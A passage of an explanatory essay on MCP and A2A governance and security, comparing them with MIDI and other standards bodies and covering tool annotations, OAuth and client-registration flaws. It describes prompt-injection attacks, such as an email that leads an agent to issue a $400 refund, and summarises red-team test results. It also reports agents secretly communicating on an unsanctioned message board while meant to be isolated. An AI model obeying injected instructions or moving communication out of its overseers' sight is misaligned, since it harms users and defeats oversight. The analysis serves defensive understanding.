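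The decision-making rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are harder to change than the protocol itself. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment. It then needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, and from two-thirds of the core maintainers. The public gets at least five days to comment. When the MCP project wrote this procedure, it considered 30 days but decided that was excessive for a group that already met every two weeks.

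Other people have to approve any change that would make MCP's leadership more accountable, so Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that only two people can decide to make it. But those two, the lead maintainers, can prevent reform by never proposing it, and the core maintainers who would vote on it owe their positions to them. Nobody can remove a lead maintainer for making unpopular decisions, although the project can remove people for misconduct or long absence, and the core maintainers can decide that a lead is unable to continue. The remaining lead then chooses the successor, and the core maintainers choose one only if no lead is left.

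Companies officially have no seats in this system. A maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, and the contributor rules require maintainers to put the project ahead of their employer. But Bucknall and colleagues found that every lead and core maintainer works for one of the eight companies at the top of the AAIF. Paul Carleton is at Anthropic, for example, and Nick Cooper is at OpenAI.

A2A explicitly gives the seats on its steering committee to companies. According to the Agent2Agent project's governance page, the committee had eight seats in March 2026, one each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Anthropic and OpenAI had none. A2A's direction therefore depended on several large software companies.

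### Eight companies and a shared seat

The AAIF doesn't write either protocol. Its governing board controls the budget, oversees publicity and considers which new projects to accept. A technical committee reviews those projects and promotes good practice. Companies can join as platinum, gold or silver members, and approved universities, non-profits and government bodies can join free as associates.

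Each platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) appoints one person to the board and one to the technical committee. The AAIF's charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the same eight have been members since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AAIF's membership page lists platinum membership at $350,000 for existing Linux Foundation members, but marks it "Not Available".

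A gold membership costs such a company $200,000. The gold members together elect one of the board's nine members and have no representative on the technical committee. The founding announcement listed 18 gold members, and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) named 18 more, including JPMorgan Chase, Lenovo and ServiceNow. At these prices, 36 gold members would pay $7.2 million in total and the eight platinum members $2.8 million, but the gold members would have only one of the nine board votes.

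The charter also protects the companies that donated the first projects. During a three-year "startup period", a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, an increase in the limit of eight, and new projects. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI have this power. Any of the three could apparently have kept Google's A2A out of the AAIF in August 2026, but none did.

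Silver and associate members have no seats on the board or the technical committee, but companies have kept joining. The AAIF told Axios in August that it had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, although its founding announcement lists 49. Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the board, argues that the foundation is more open than its voting rules suggest. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members at every level can join seven working groups on subjects such as security, identity and payments. But the working groups only make proposals, and the board and technical committee decide on them.

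Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with two other funds inside the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) maintains Kubernetes, which runs applications across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation maintains a toolkit for building AI models. Their boards give smaller members more seats:

| Members | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
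| Gold | One seat in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Four, for technical and user representatives | Two, for associates and the technical council |

Thirty-six gold members would have three seats under the CNCF's rules and twelve under the PyTorch Foundation's, which would be enough to outvote eight platinum members. Neither foundation limits the number of platinum members or gives donors vetoes during a startup period. In its charter, the CNCF also rejects "pay-to-play" decision-making and reserves an advisory board for companies that use its software without selling it, while the AAIF has nothing similar.

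Some of MCP's maintainers also hold positions in the AAIF. A lead maintainer chairs its technical committee, a core maintainer is co-chair, and a third maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. This overlap makes it easier to coordinate the work but harder for one body to check another.

### Does MCP need a small group in charge?

Bucknall and colleagues also compare these arrangements with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols. Like the AAIF, the IETF has no legal power to make anyone use its standards. But it has no members or dues, and anyone can join a working group. The group's chair looks for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, and participants sometimes hum to show support for an idea.

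The IETF chooses many of its leaders through a committee of ten people drawn at random from regular participants. Attending three of the last five meetings is one way to qualify for the draw. Most leaders serve two-year terms, but twenty eligible participants can petition to remove one early. Another randomly chosen committee then considers the petition and can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority. MCP's contributors have no equivalent power over Soria Parra or Delimarsky.

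The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Technology companies pay employees to take part full-time as "individuals", and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of its draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Critics say its confrontational style drives away non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend copying the IETF exactly. They worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products, block a feature that would help a competitor or neglect a security measure that their employers didn't want, but they don't accuse those leaders of abusing their power.

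MCP may need a small group in charge because it is changing so fast. The project says it deliberately limits the number of core maintainers to keep a "coherent technical vision while the project scales". When the maintainers made MCP stateless, they had to change several connected parts of the protocol together. A large committee might have kept sessions as an option to please companies that had built around them. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that concentrated power could help security, because the leaders could make it a priority without persuading everyone else.

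The internet's history offers some support for this reply. In the 1980s, governments and large computer companies backed a rival set of protocols called OSI, which national delegations negotiated before working versions existed. Reconciling so many interests made OSI so complex that companies struggled to build compatible products. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their work by email over the internet protocols they had hoped to replace. But the internet protocols' developers also had an open process, and they insisted on working software. OSI's failure is therefore a weak argument against letting contributors remove their leaders, because the mistake was negotiating too much before testing anything.

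PyTorch is a closer comparison because it also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without slowing technical decisions, since it would matter only if the core maintainers lost confidence in a lead. The need for coherence is therefore a much better justification for a small group than for leaders whom nobody can remove. MCP's rules also set no date for ending concentrated control, if it is meant to be temporary, and only the AAIF's donor vetoes have a time limit.

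Another reply is that unhappy developers can leave. The project publishes its specification and code under the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish them. A breakaway group could start with a complete copy of MCP, though it would probably need another name because the Linux Foundation controls the trademark rules. It would have difficulty persuading anyone to switch, because the companies most able to support a competitor already belong to the AAIF and a new protocol would begin with far fewer compatible tools.

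*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of the AAIF. It treats the number of members as less important than companies having created a neutral home for these protocols so early. Seven of the eight authors work for Microsoft, which has a platinum seat, but the point is reasonable. If Anthropic had kept MCP, OpenAI and Google would be depending on a standard that a competitor could change or restrict alone. The AAIF reduces that danger more for the companies at the top than for everyone below them.

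### How the arrangements compare with MIDI's

Sequential's rivals could change its proposal before any MIDI instrument went on sale, whereas OpenAI had to decide whether to adopt MCP after Anthropic had designed and released it. A2A is closer to MIDI in this respect because IBM merged a competing protocol into it, though Google, like Anthropic, released its protocol before rivals shared control of it.

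OpenAI has influenced MCP since then, most clearly through MCP Apps, which lets a tool show an interactive chart or form inside a chat. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it from OpenAI's developer kit and a community project called MCP-UI, and released it as an official extension in January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's VS Code supported it. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutrality for this cooperation. But the foundation was less than two months old when MCP Apps came out, and OpenAI had supported MCP since March 2025, so the two companies might have cooperated anyway.

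A small company can join the MIDI Association and vote on new specifications for $600 a year. A company of the same size pays the AAIF $10,000, or $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation, and gets no seat on the board. Even platinum members get no formal vote on MCP's specification, which the maintainers decide. Individuals can become maintainers without paying or representing a company. An independent programmer could therefore gain more authority over MCP than an individual member can have over MIDI, although none has reached the top group of maintainers.

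MIDI also divides power between the Japanese and American associations, which must both agree to a change. No outside body has to approve a change to the MCP protocol, though LF Projects has to approve changes to MCP's governance.

Neither industry has given users much say. Musicians never got a vote in the manufacturers' associations. MCP's users include businesses that run agents and people whose email or bank accounts those agents can reach, and neither group has its own representatives in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Some businesses still have influence. Bloomberg, which uses agents in its financial products, has a platinum seat, and the core maintainers are supposed to consider companies that run MCP in production when they choose new core maintainers. The rules don't mention ordinary people, who can comment in public forums but would need to contribute regularly to the project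 to gain any standing. By August 2026 the AAIF also had associate members such as Stanford University and the physics laboratory CERN, but associates can't vote.

Much as MIDI uses manufacturers' numbers to identify private additions, MCP uses internet domain names, written backwards, to identify extensions, according to MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28: The Stateless Release Candidate, Explained*. The official extension for long-running jobs is `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`, and a company that owned example.com could start its own extension names with `com.example`. Domain registration already prevents two companies from owning the same domain, so MCP doesn't need an association to hand out numbers.

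A synthesizer skips another maker's System Exclusive message. In MCP, by contrast, the client lists the extensions it supports, and the server can do the same. If a chat app doesn't support MCP Apps, for instance, the server can return plain text instead of an interactive form.

MCP also lets privately developed extensions become official without requiring everyone to adopt them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that extensions have their own versions and can change separately from the core protocol. AWS contributed the tasks extension, for example, but a simple weather server can ignore it. Roland's GS similarly extended MIDI's list of sounds, but musicians usually had to read the manual or try the instrument to find out whether the added sounds would work.

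### Five versions in 21 months

MCP has had five versions since November 2024, at intervals of about five, three, five and eight months. The pace has slowed but is still much faster than that of MIDI, which took 37 years to go from version 1.0 to 2.0. Some of MCP's features have been short-lived. For example, the maintainers added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025 and removed it that June without a transition period.

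The fifth version, released on 28 July 2026, made more breaking changes than any earlier version. According to the Model Context Protocol's 2026 changelog, the removed features include the handshake, sessions, the "ping" message that checked whether a connection was still working, and the ability to resume an interrupted data stream. A client that loses its connection during a reply must now resend the whole request.

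The twelve-month rule was introduced in the same release, too late to apply to handshakes and sessions. Developers had about two months between the May draft and the final version in July. They can keep older clients working if their servers support both versions, but they have to do the extra work themselves.

Under the final text of SEP-2596, the twelve months begin when the maintainers release the version that first marks a feature as deprecated, or due for removal. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated three features: roots, which tell a server which folders it may use; sampling, which lets a server ask the client's language model for text; and logging. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) page, all three can be removed in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. The core maintainers must still decide to remove them, and can wait as long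 as they like. A method that clients use to register for authorisation has the same earliest removal date.

The 90-day exception applies only when a feature creates an active security risk that the maintainers can't fix any other way. To use it, they need a published warning about the flaw or documented attacks. They can also deprecate a feature because few people use it, but MCP has no shared system for measuring use, so for now they rely on reports from the maintainers of the developer kits.

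HTTP+SSE, an older way of connecting over the web, gets less protection. The MCP release announcement promised users a year to move away from it. But SEP-2596 gives them only three months from the date it became final, because the project had called HTTP+SSE deprecated since March 2025. A company that planned around the announcement could have less time than it expected. It would still have until the next version of MCP, because the maintainers can remove a feature only in a new release.

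Twelve months is a short guarantee compared with MIDI, where a keyboard from 1983 still works with new equipment. Much of the difference comes from how easily the products can be updated. A musician in 1984 might have needed a dealer to update a synthesizer, whereas the operator of an MCP server can install new software in an afternoon. Frequent changes also let MCP's maintainers fix early mistakes, while MIDI's users lived with a slow cable and 128 steps of velocity for decades. But someone has to rewrite each server, and a small business that paid a contractor to build one may have nobody to do it.

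The developer kits could soften these changes by supporting older versions for longer. SEP-2596 notes that if a kit supports only the latest version, a developer who rarely updates it could go straight from a version in which a feature works to one in which it has gone, without seeing the warning. The proposal leaves the question open but recommends requiring the main kits to support every version from at least the previous twelve months. That would need another decision from the same core maintainers, subject to the same two vetoes.

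## Why do permissions make the comparison with MIDI fail?

The comparison with MIDI fails because MCP and MIDI messages differ in the harm they can do and in who suffers it. Frequent new versions are a nuisance for people who run MCP servers, but they aren't why it fails.

### Who pays for a bad tool call

A bad tool call can harm someone other than the customer, whereas a bad MIDI port usually harmed the customer, who heard the fault immediately and could return the instrument.

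Suppose a small clinic connects an agent to its appointment system through an MCP server. The clinic's manager chose both the agent and the server, while the patients had no say and probably don't know that either exists. One day the agent sends a list of appointments to the wrong address. The manager sees an ordinary reply confirming that the message went out, and may learn of the mistake months later or never. Disconnecting the server won't bring the list back. The manager, who has lost very little, is the only one who can punish the server's maker by buying a different server.

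An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard would cost the server's maker $20,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of harm. If all the harm fell on the maker's customers, and they noticed it, they would pay up to $100,000 more for the safer server, and the maker would add the safeguard. But if $85,000 of the harm falls on patients, customers will pay at most $15,000 more, which is less than the safeguard costs. The maker will then leave it out, even though it would prevent $80,000 more harm than it costs.

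The incentive is weaker here but still exists. A clinic that leaks records may lose patients or break privacy law, so some of the harm falls on the clinic and perhaps on the maker. Many tool calls also resemble a MIDI note, because the user bears the result of an error such as a wrong forecast from `get_weather`. And MIDI itself stopped being harmless once a website could send new firmware to a Launchpad. But businesses probably want agents mostly for the calls that move money, change records or read correspondence.

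More thorough product testing wouldn't make up for the weaker incentive. MCP's maintainers already do more testing than MIDI's associations did. A 2026 rule in the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted proposals requires conformance tests before a change to the specification can become final. Such a test can catch a missing field, but not a request that nobody authorised. For example, a call to `delete_file` for the user's own rough notes and one for a colleague's contract on a shared drive differ only in the file name.

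### Four hints

MCP does have a place for information about risk. Since March 2025, a server's author has been able to attach tool annotations, which are labels describing what a tool does. One is only a display name. The other four are yes-or-no hints, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in a blog post in March 2026:

| Annotation | Question | Answer if the label is missing | What a client might do |
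|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, not just add to it? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the client safely repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with people or systems outside a closed set? | Yes | Check the results for untrusted text if yes |

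An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but issuing the same refund twice pays the customer twice.

A client that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that might change or destroy things, do damage if called repeatedly, and bring in text from strangers. This gives developers a reason to label their harmless tools, because otherwise users will see unnecessary warnings. But the maintainers report that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

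Suppose a server offers this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "tidy_folder",
  "description": "Clears out old drafts",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "folder": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["folder"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `tidy_folder` tool is labeled read-only, but it deletes files. A user asks the agent to make some room in the Documents folder, and the model picks `tidy_folder`. The host lets read-only tools run without confirmation, so it looks up the label, finds `true` and shows no dialog. The client sends a valid request. The server deletes forty drafts and sends back a valid reply with a `resultType` of "complete". The user discovers the deletion only when they look for one of the drafts.

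The server's author may not have meant any harm. They might have copied another tool along with its label, or the first version of `tidy_folder` might only have listed old drafts. Even so, a false label is worse than none, because without a label the cautious default would have applied and the user would have seen a dialog before anything happened.

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification states that clients "MUST" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But each client decides which servers to trust, and the maintainers say that most clients treat an installed server as trusted. The user in this example had installed the server, so the client could skip the confirmation without breaking the rule.

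When Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's co-inventor, reviewed the original proposal, he thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with them otherwise. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. Their documentation for C# developers, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, comes close to Hosmer's position, advising that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

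MIDI's implementation charts had the same weakness, because nobody checked them. But a musician who relied on a wrong chart could hear that the two instruments didn't work well together.

### Hint or contract

In the March 2026 post, the maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. They argue that anyone proposing a new annotation that would be useful only when true is asking for a contract, and that contracts belong in the systems that control access or run the software.

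The host could enforce "read-only" for `tidy_folder` by running the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can open the Documents folder but not change it. The attempt to delete a draft would then fail, regardless of the tool's label. For a server elsewhere on the internet, the company holding the files could use OAuth to issue credentials that allow only reading. In both cases, someone other than the tool's author provides the protection.

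A client can safely let an unverified label make it more careful, but not less. If it shows a warning because a tool is labeled "destructive" and the label is wrong, the user makes one unnecessary click. If it skips a confirmation because a tool is labeled "read-only" and the label is wrong, the user can lose forty drafts. In the second case, the client is treating the label as a contract rather than a hint. The maintainers' own example of how to use `readOnlyHint` is to skip the confirmation, though they add that this makes sense only if the client trusts the hint.

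Annotations can still be useful. A company that writes its own servers knows who labelled the tools, and can combine the labels with other evidence to enforce a rule such as "no destructive action without approval". But the maintainers found that companies had barely begun to use them. In March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in use was a read-only mode from the code-hosting company GitHub, and about 17 per cent of its users had turned it on.

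### Two safe tools and one leak

Even if every label were true, an agent could still do harm by combining tools. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: reading private data, reading text that an attacker might have written, and sending information out.

The attack works through prompt injection, a term Willison coined. An attacker places instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. An agent that can read a user's email is especially exposed, since anyone can send it instructions by emailing the user.

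Consider two tools from different companies:

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Can send data out | Changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contracts` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `read_web_page` | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The second tool can send data out because requesting a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain words from a contract. Neither tool changes anything, so both developers can honestly label their tools "read-only". An agent with both tools has all three abilities, though neither tool has all three alone, and a host that runs read-only tools without confirmation won't ask the user about either.

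Neither tool's developer could have put this danger on a label, because neither knew that a user would install the other tool. The maintainers accept this in their March post, where they describe risk as belonging to the session and not to any one server. They write that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Occasionally one server has all three abilities, as Willison says GitHub's did, but in that case its maker can fix it.

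According to Willison, the makers of AI products have usually fixed these holes quickly, most often by blocking the route out. They can't do this when a user combines tools from several companies. MCP makes such combinations easy because an agent that supports it can use tools from any number of companies, including pairs that nobody has considered together.

The existing hints help a little. `search_contracts` works with a closed set of documents and `read_web_page` doesn't, so a host could detect the mixture from their `openWorldHint` labels and add precautions. But the label doesn't distinguish private contracts from train timetables, because both are closed sets. A commenter on Willison's newsletter suggested three new labels, one for each ability. The host could then check which of these abilities the session's tools have and refuse to let one task use all three. It could also require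 approval for anything sent out after the agent has read a stranger's text.

Two engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels of this kind, based on problems they met when running MCP in their products. They also lead a group that reviews this and other proposals, but it can only make recommendations under MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026. The proposal is not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October. The maintainers also don't mention safety labels for tools among the planned work on their roadmap of 16 November 2026, though they say they may still include work that isn't listed.

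The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027. Under the schedule in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), a proposal must be final by mid-January or wait for the September release. Even once released, the labels would still be hints. An honest author could use them to warn a host about `read_web_page`, but a dishonest author could leave the warning out.

### Messages outside the standard

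A standard also constrains only those who use it. A manufacturer that ignored MIDI mainly hurt itself, but an agent that bypasses a standard may still reach everything it needs.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents did something similar. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents didn't need A2A to find each other or exchange messages, so stricter rules in A2A would have made no difference. Only the company running the computers could have closed the channel.

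Tools have the same problem on a smaller scale. MCP's maintainers point out that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the host. A label on an MCP tool can't restrict what the agent does through another route.

### Leaving safety to the host

MCP's defenders can reply that the protocol isn't meant to handle any of this. MIDI's designers agreed only on what instruments had in common, and MCP's designers made a similar choice. Their principles, listed on the Model Context Protocol architecture page, include making servers "extremely easy to build", keeping the core minimal and leaving the complicated work to hosts. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise presents optional extensions as a way to keep the core "small and focused".

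Much of this reply is right. Only the host has access to the whole conversation, so only it can detect that `search_contracts` and `read_web_page` are in the same session. Compulsory annotations could still be false, and they would give honest authors more work. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want many more labels than MCP has. One compulsory rule would probably suit neither group.

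Hosts can also provide protection that no label can. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because it removes one of the three abilities using fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker might also fool. He had long been suspicious of products that claim to detect, say, 95 per cent of attacks. If an attacker sends 20 different messages, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

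But a thin protocol protects people only if hosts do their part, usually by asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. In an experiment that gives better evidence, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

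The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But users who were doing their own work began a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. People can pay attention, though, and users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval as a whole. They probably find it easier to judge a plan than the fiftieth command in a row.

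Anthropic's solution is an automated check that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It caught 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both together would have caught 943. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This supports the thin-protocol reply, since Anthropic made a large improvement in its own host without changing MCP. But it also shows how much depends on which host a person happens to use. In July 2026 a testing company, Trajectory Labs, gave several models the same browser tools through MCP and tried 72 prompt-injection attacks on each, ten times apiece:

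| Model and host | Attacks that succeeded with the automated check | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | None | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic commissioned and published this test, and OpenAI updated its check shortly before publication, so the test is a poor guide to which product is safer now. In August, Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package disguised as part of a routine setup. But the MCP tools were the same in every trial, so an attack that never succeeded in one product succeeded in another because of differences in the models and hosts, which MCP's maintainers don't control.

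The thin-protocol reply also depends on a user being present to give permission. Under the Model Context Protocol's draft extension for file transfers, published in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether to send it. Somebody has to write that policy, and a company running agents overnight will want one that rarely stops the agents.

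Host makers also have mixed incentives. Auto mode was good for business as well as safety, because customers disliked the constant prompts, and Anthropic says teams using it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful, so OpenAI made it optional, and its head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone. Users decide whether the extra protection is worth the lost features, but the agent can also read emails from their correspondents, who can't turn the mode on.

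## How well do the agent protocols' permission mechanisms work?

The server that runs a tool can refuse a call, whatever label the tool has. MCP mainly uses OAuth to decide when to refuse. OAuth lets a person give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. It is good at establishing which program may use which account if server operators implement it correctly, but many haven't. It is much weaker at establishing whether the account's owner wanted a particular action.

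### One token, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to handle complaints. Another company stores the shop's orders and runs an MCP server with two tools, `find_order` and `issue_refund`. The owner could give the agent the shop's password, but then the agent could do everything the owner can. With OAuth, the agent's client instead gets a token, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests. The token works only for certain purposes and usually for a limited time.

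An authorisation server issues the token. The company storing the orders may run this server itself or use a separate identity service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page describes the process, which for the shop would go like this:

1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with directions for finding the authorisation server. The reply should also name the scope the client needs, such as `orders:read`.
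2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server.
3. The client invents a secret and opens the owner's browser at the authorisation server's login page. It includes a scrambled version of the secret, the scope, and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
4. The owner logs in and approves the request. The client never receives the password.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a one-time code.
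6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for a token. A thief who had only the code couldn't do this.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

A token's scope is the set of things it permits. The company running the server names the scopes, so `orders:read` might let the agent look up orders and `refunds:create` might let it issue refunds. A token's audience is the server it is meant for. If a token had no audience, a dishonest weather server that received it from a client could try using it to access the shop's orders.

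The MCP server has to check that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, was issued for that server and covers the request. If the token is invalid, the server replies with error 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should reply with error 403 and name the scope required, so that the client can ask the owner to grant it.

This works well for keeping an agent away from things it doesn't need. If the owner approves only `orders:read`, the server will refuse every refund, even if a prompt injection in a customer's email causes the model to request one. According to the Model Context Protocol tools page, a server can also leave `issue_refund` off the list of tools it sends to that client, which hides the tool from the model.

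Suppose the owner has approved refunds, and the model obeys hidden instructions in an email to refund $400. The client attaches the same token that it would use for a proper refund, and the token passes every check. The token shows only that the owner once agreed to let this client issue refunds, not that the owner wants this particular refund.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data a system can reach, from action control, which applies at the moment the system acts. A scope such as `refunds:create` concerns an action, but the owner grants it in advance for every refund the agent might issue.

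MCP allows a server to choose the required scope from the details of a request, so a careful company could narrow the permission by requiring `refunds:small` for refunds up to $50 and `refunds:large` for anything above. If the shop's owner had approved only small refunds, the injected email could then cost the shop at most $50, though a hundred such emails could still cost $5,000. The owner can't add these scopes if the company doesn't offer them.

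Permissions also tend to grow. A client that needs an extra scope should request its earlier ones again with it, so that the agent doesn't lose access halfway through a job. An agent that needed to issue one refund may therefore keep that power for later jobs. It may also keep it for a long time, because a client can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without the owner logging in again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that agents can continue working long after a person was last involved.

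### What the July 2026 version requires

MCP's rules are strictest about how programs handle tokens and more relaxed about involving people:

| Practice | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using MCP's authorisation system at all | Optional |
| Controlling access to a server's tools | Required |
| Checking that a token is for this server | Required, if the server uses the system |
| Refusing to forward a client's token to another service | Required, if the server uses the system |
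| Issuing tokens that expire quickly | Recommended |
| Letting a person refuse a tool call | Recommended |
| Showing the user a tool's input before sending it | Recommended |
| Logging tool calls for later audit | Recommended |

The first two rows are compatible because servers have different access needs. A weather server can reasonably answer anybody, so it needs no login. A server with customer records needs some kind of access control, but its operator could use a fixed key instead of OAuth. Under MCP, servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the host should get their credentials from the computer's settings instead of following the protocol's OAuth rules.

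A host can make every tool call without asking the user, displaying the input or keeping a log, because the tools page advises these steps but doesn't require them. There is a case for this leniency, since an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. But it also lets a product conform to MCP while leaving the shop's owner unaware of the $400 refund.

Tabata counts six improvements to authorisation in the July version and notes that none of them is a new concept in OAuth. One protects clients that use several authorisation servers, because a malicious server might trick such a client into handing over a code issued by another. The client must now check that each reply names the server it sent the request to.

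However, authorisation servers are only advised to include their names. If a server hasn't advertised that it includes its name and then leaves it out, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version, which gives operators of existing servers time to add it.

### Registering a client nobody knows

An authorisation server needs the identity of the program requesting access and an address to send the authorisation code to. Traditionally, developers register each program by hand with each service. Connecting 20 apps to 500 servers this way could take 10,000 registrations.

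In March 2025, MCP adopted Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client send its details, including its return address, to the authorisation server and receive an ID automatically. This works even if the developers of the two programs have had no contact. But an attacker can also register with their own return address and try to persuade someone to approve the request. If the person approves it, the server sends the authorisation code to the attacker. Checking the return address against the registered one doesn't prevent this, because the attacker registered it.

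In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues investigated how many servers had this and similar flaws. They found 28,715 possible servers using two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. About 41 per cent of these offered their tools without authentication, 29 per cent used fixed keys or tokens, and 30 per cent used OAuth.

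Most of the unprotected servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company running that server had intended it for internal use and forgotten to add a login.

To examine OAuth more closely, the researchers looked for servers that allowed automatic registration, since registering with each one by hand would have taken too long. Of the 2,428 servers using OAuth, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. The researchers excluded duplicates, servers that didn't work, 316 that companies had restricted with strict access controls, and some others, which left 119. They connected to these with an ordinary coding assistant, recorded the traffic and altered some requests to see what each server would accept. They confirmed the flaws by hand, using their own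 accounts, and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets an anonymous client register any return address | 114 |
| Lets a client omit the secret or use a weaker form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Doesn't strictly check the return address against the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client that never registered | 12 |

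Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 servers (96.6 per cent) had one or both of the registration flaws, shown in the first and last rows.

The 96.6 per cent figure for registration flaws can't be generalised to all MCP servers, because the sample covered only 1.5 per cent of the live servers and included only those with automatic registration. The servers that companies had restricted may well be safer. The first row also probably reflects automatic registration itself more than the developers, since its whole purpose is to let unknown clients register. An attacker would still need a victim to approve the request.

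But the flaws can make each other worse. MCP requires clients to use the secret described above, yet an attacker can write a client that doesn't. If the server accepts requests without the secret, a stolen code may be enough to get a token. The study led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for servers that let clients register any return address.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were already replacing automatic registration when the study came out in May 2026. Carleton and Parecki (2025) had proposed the replacement in July 2025, in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, and the protocol's November 2025 version recommended it. Bucknall and colleagues discuss the study as if it helped cause the change, but the dates fit another reason they give, that automatic registration demanded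 more expertise than many server developers had.

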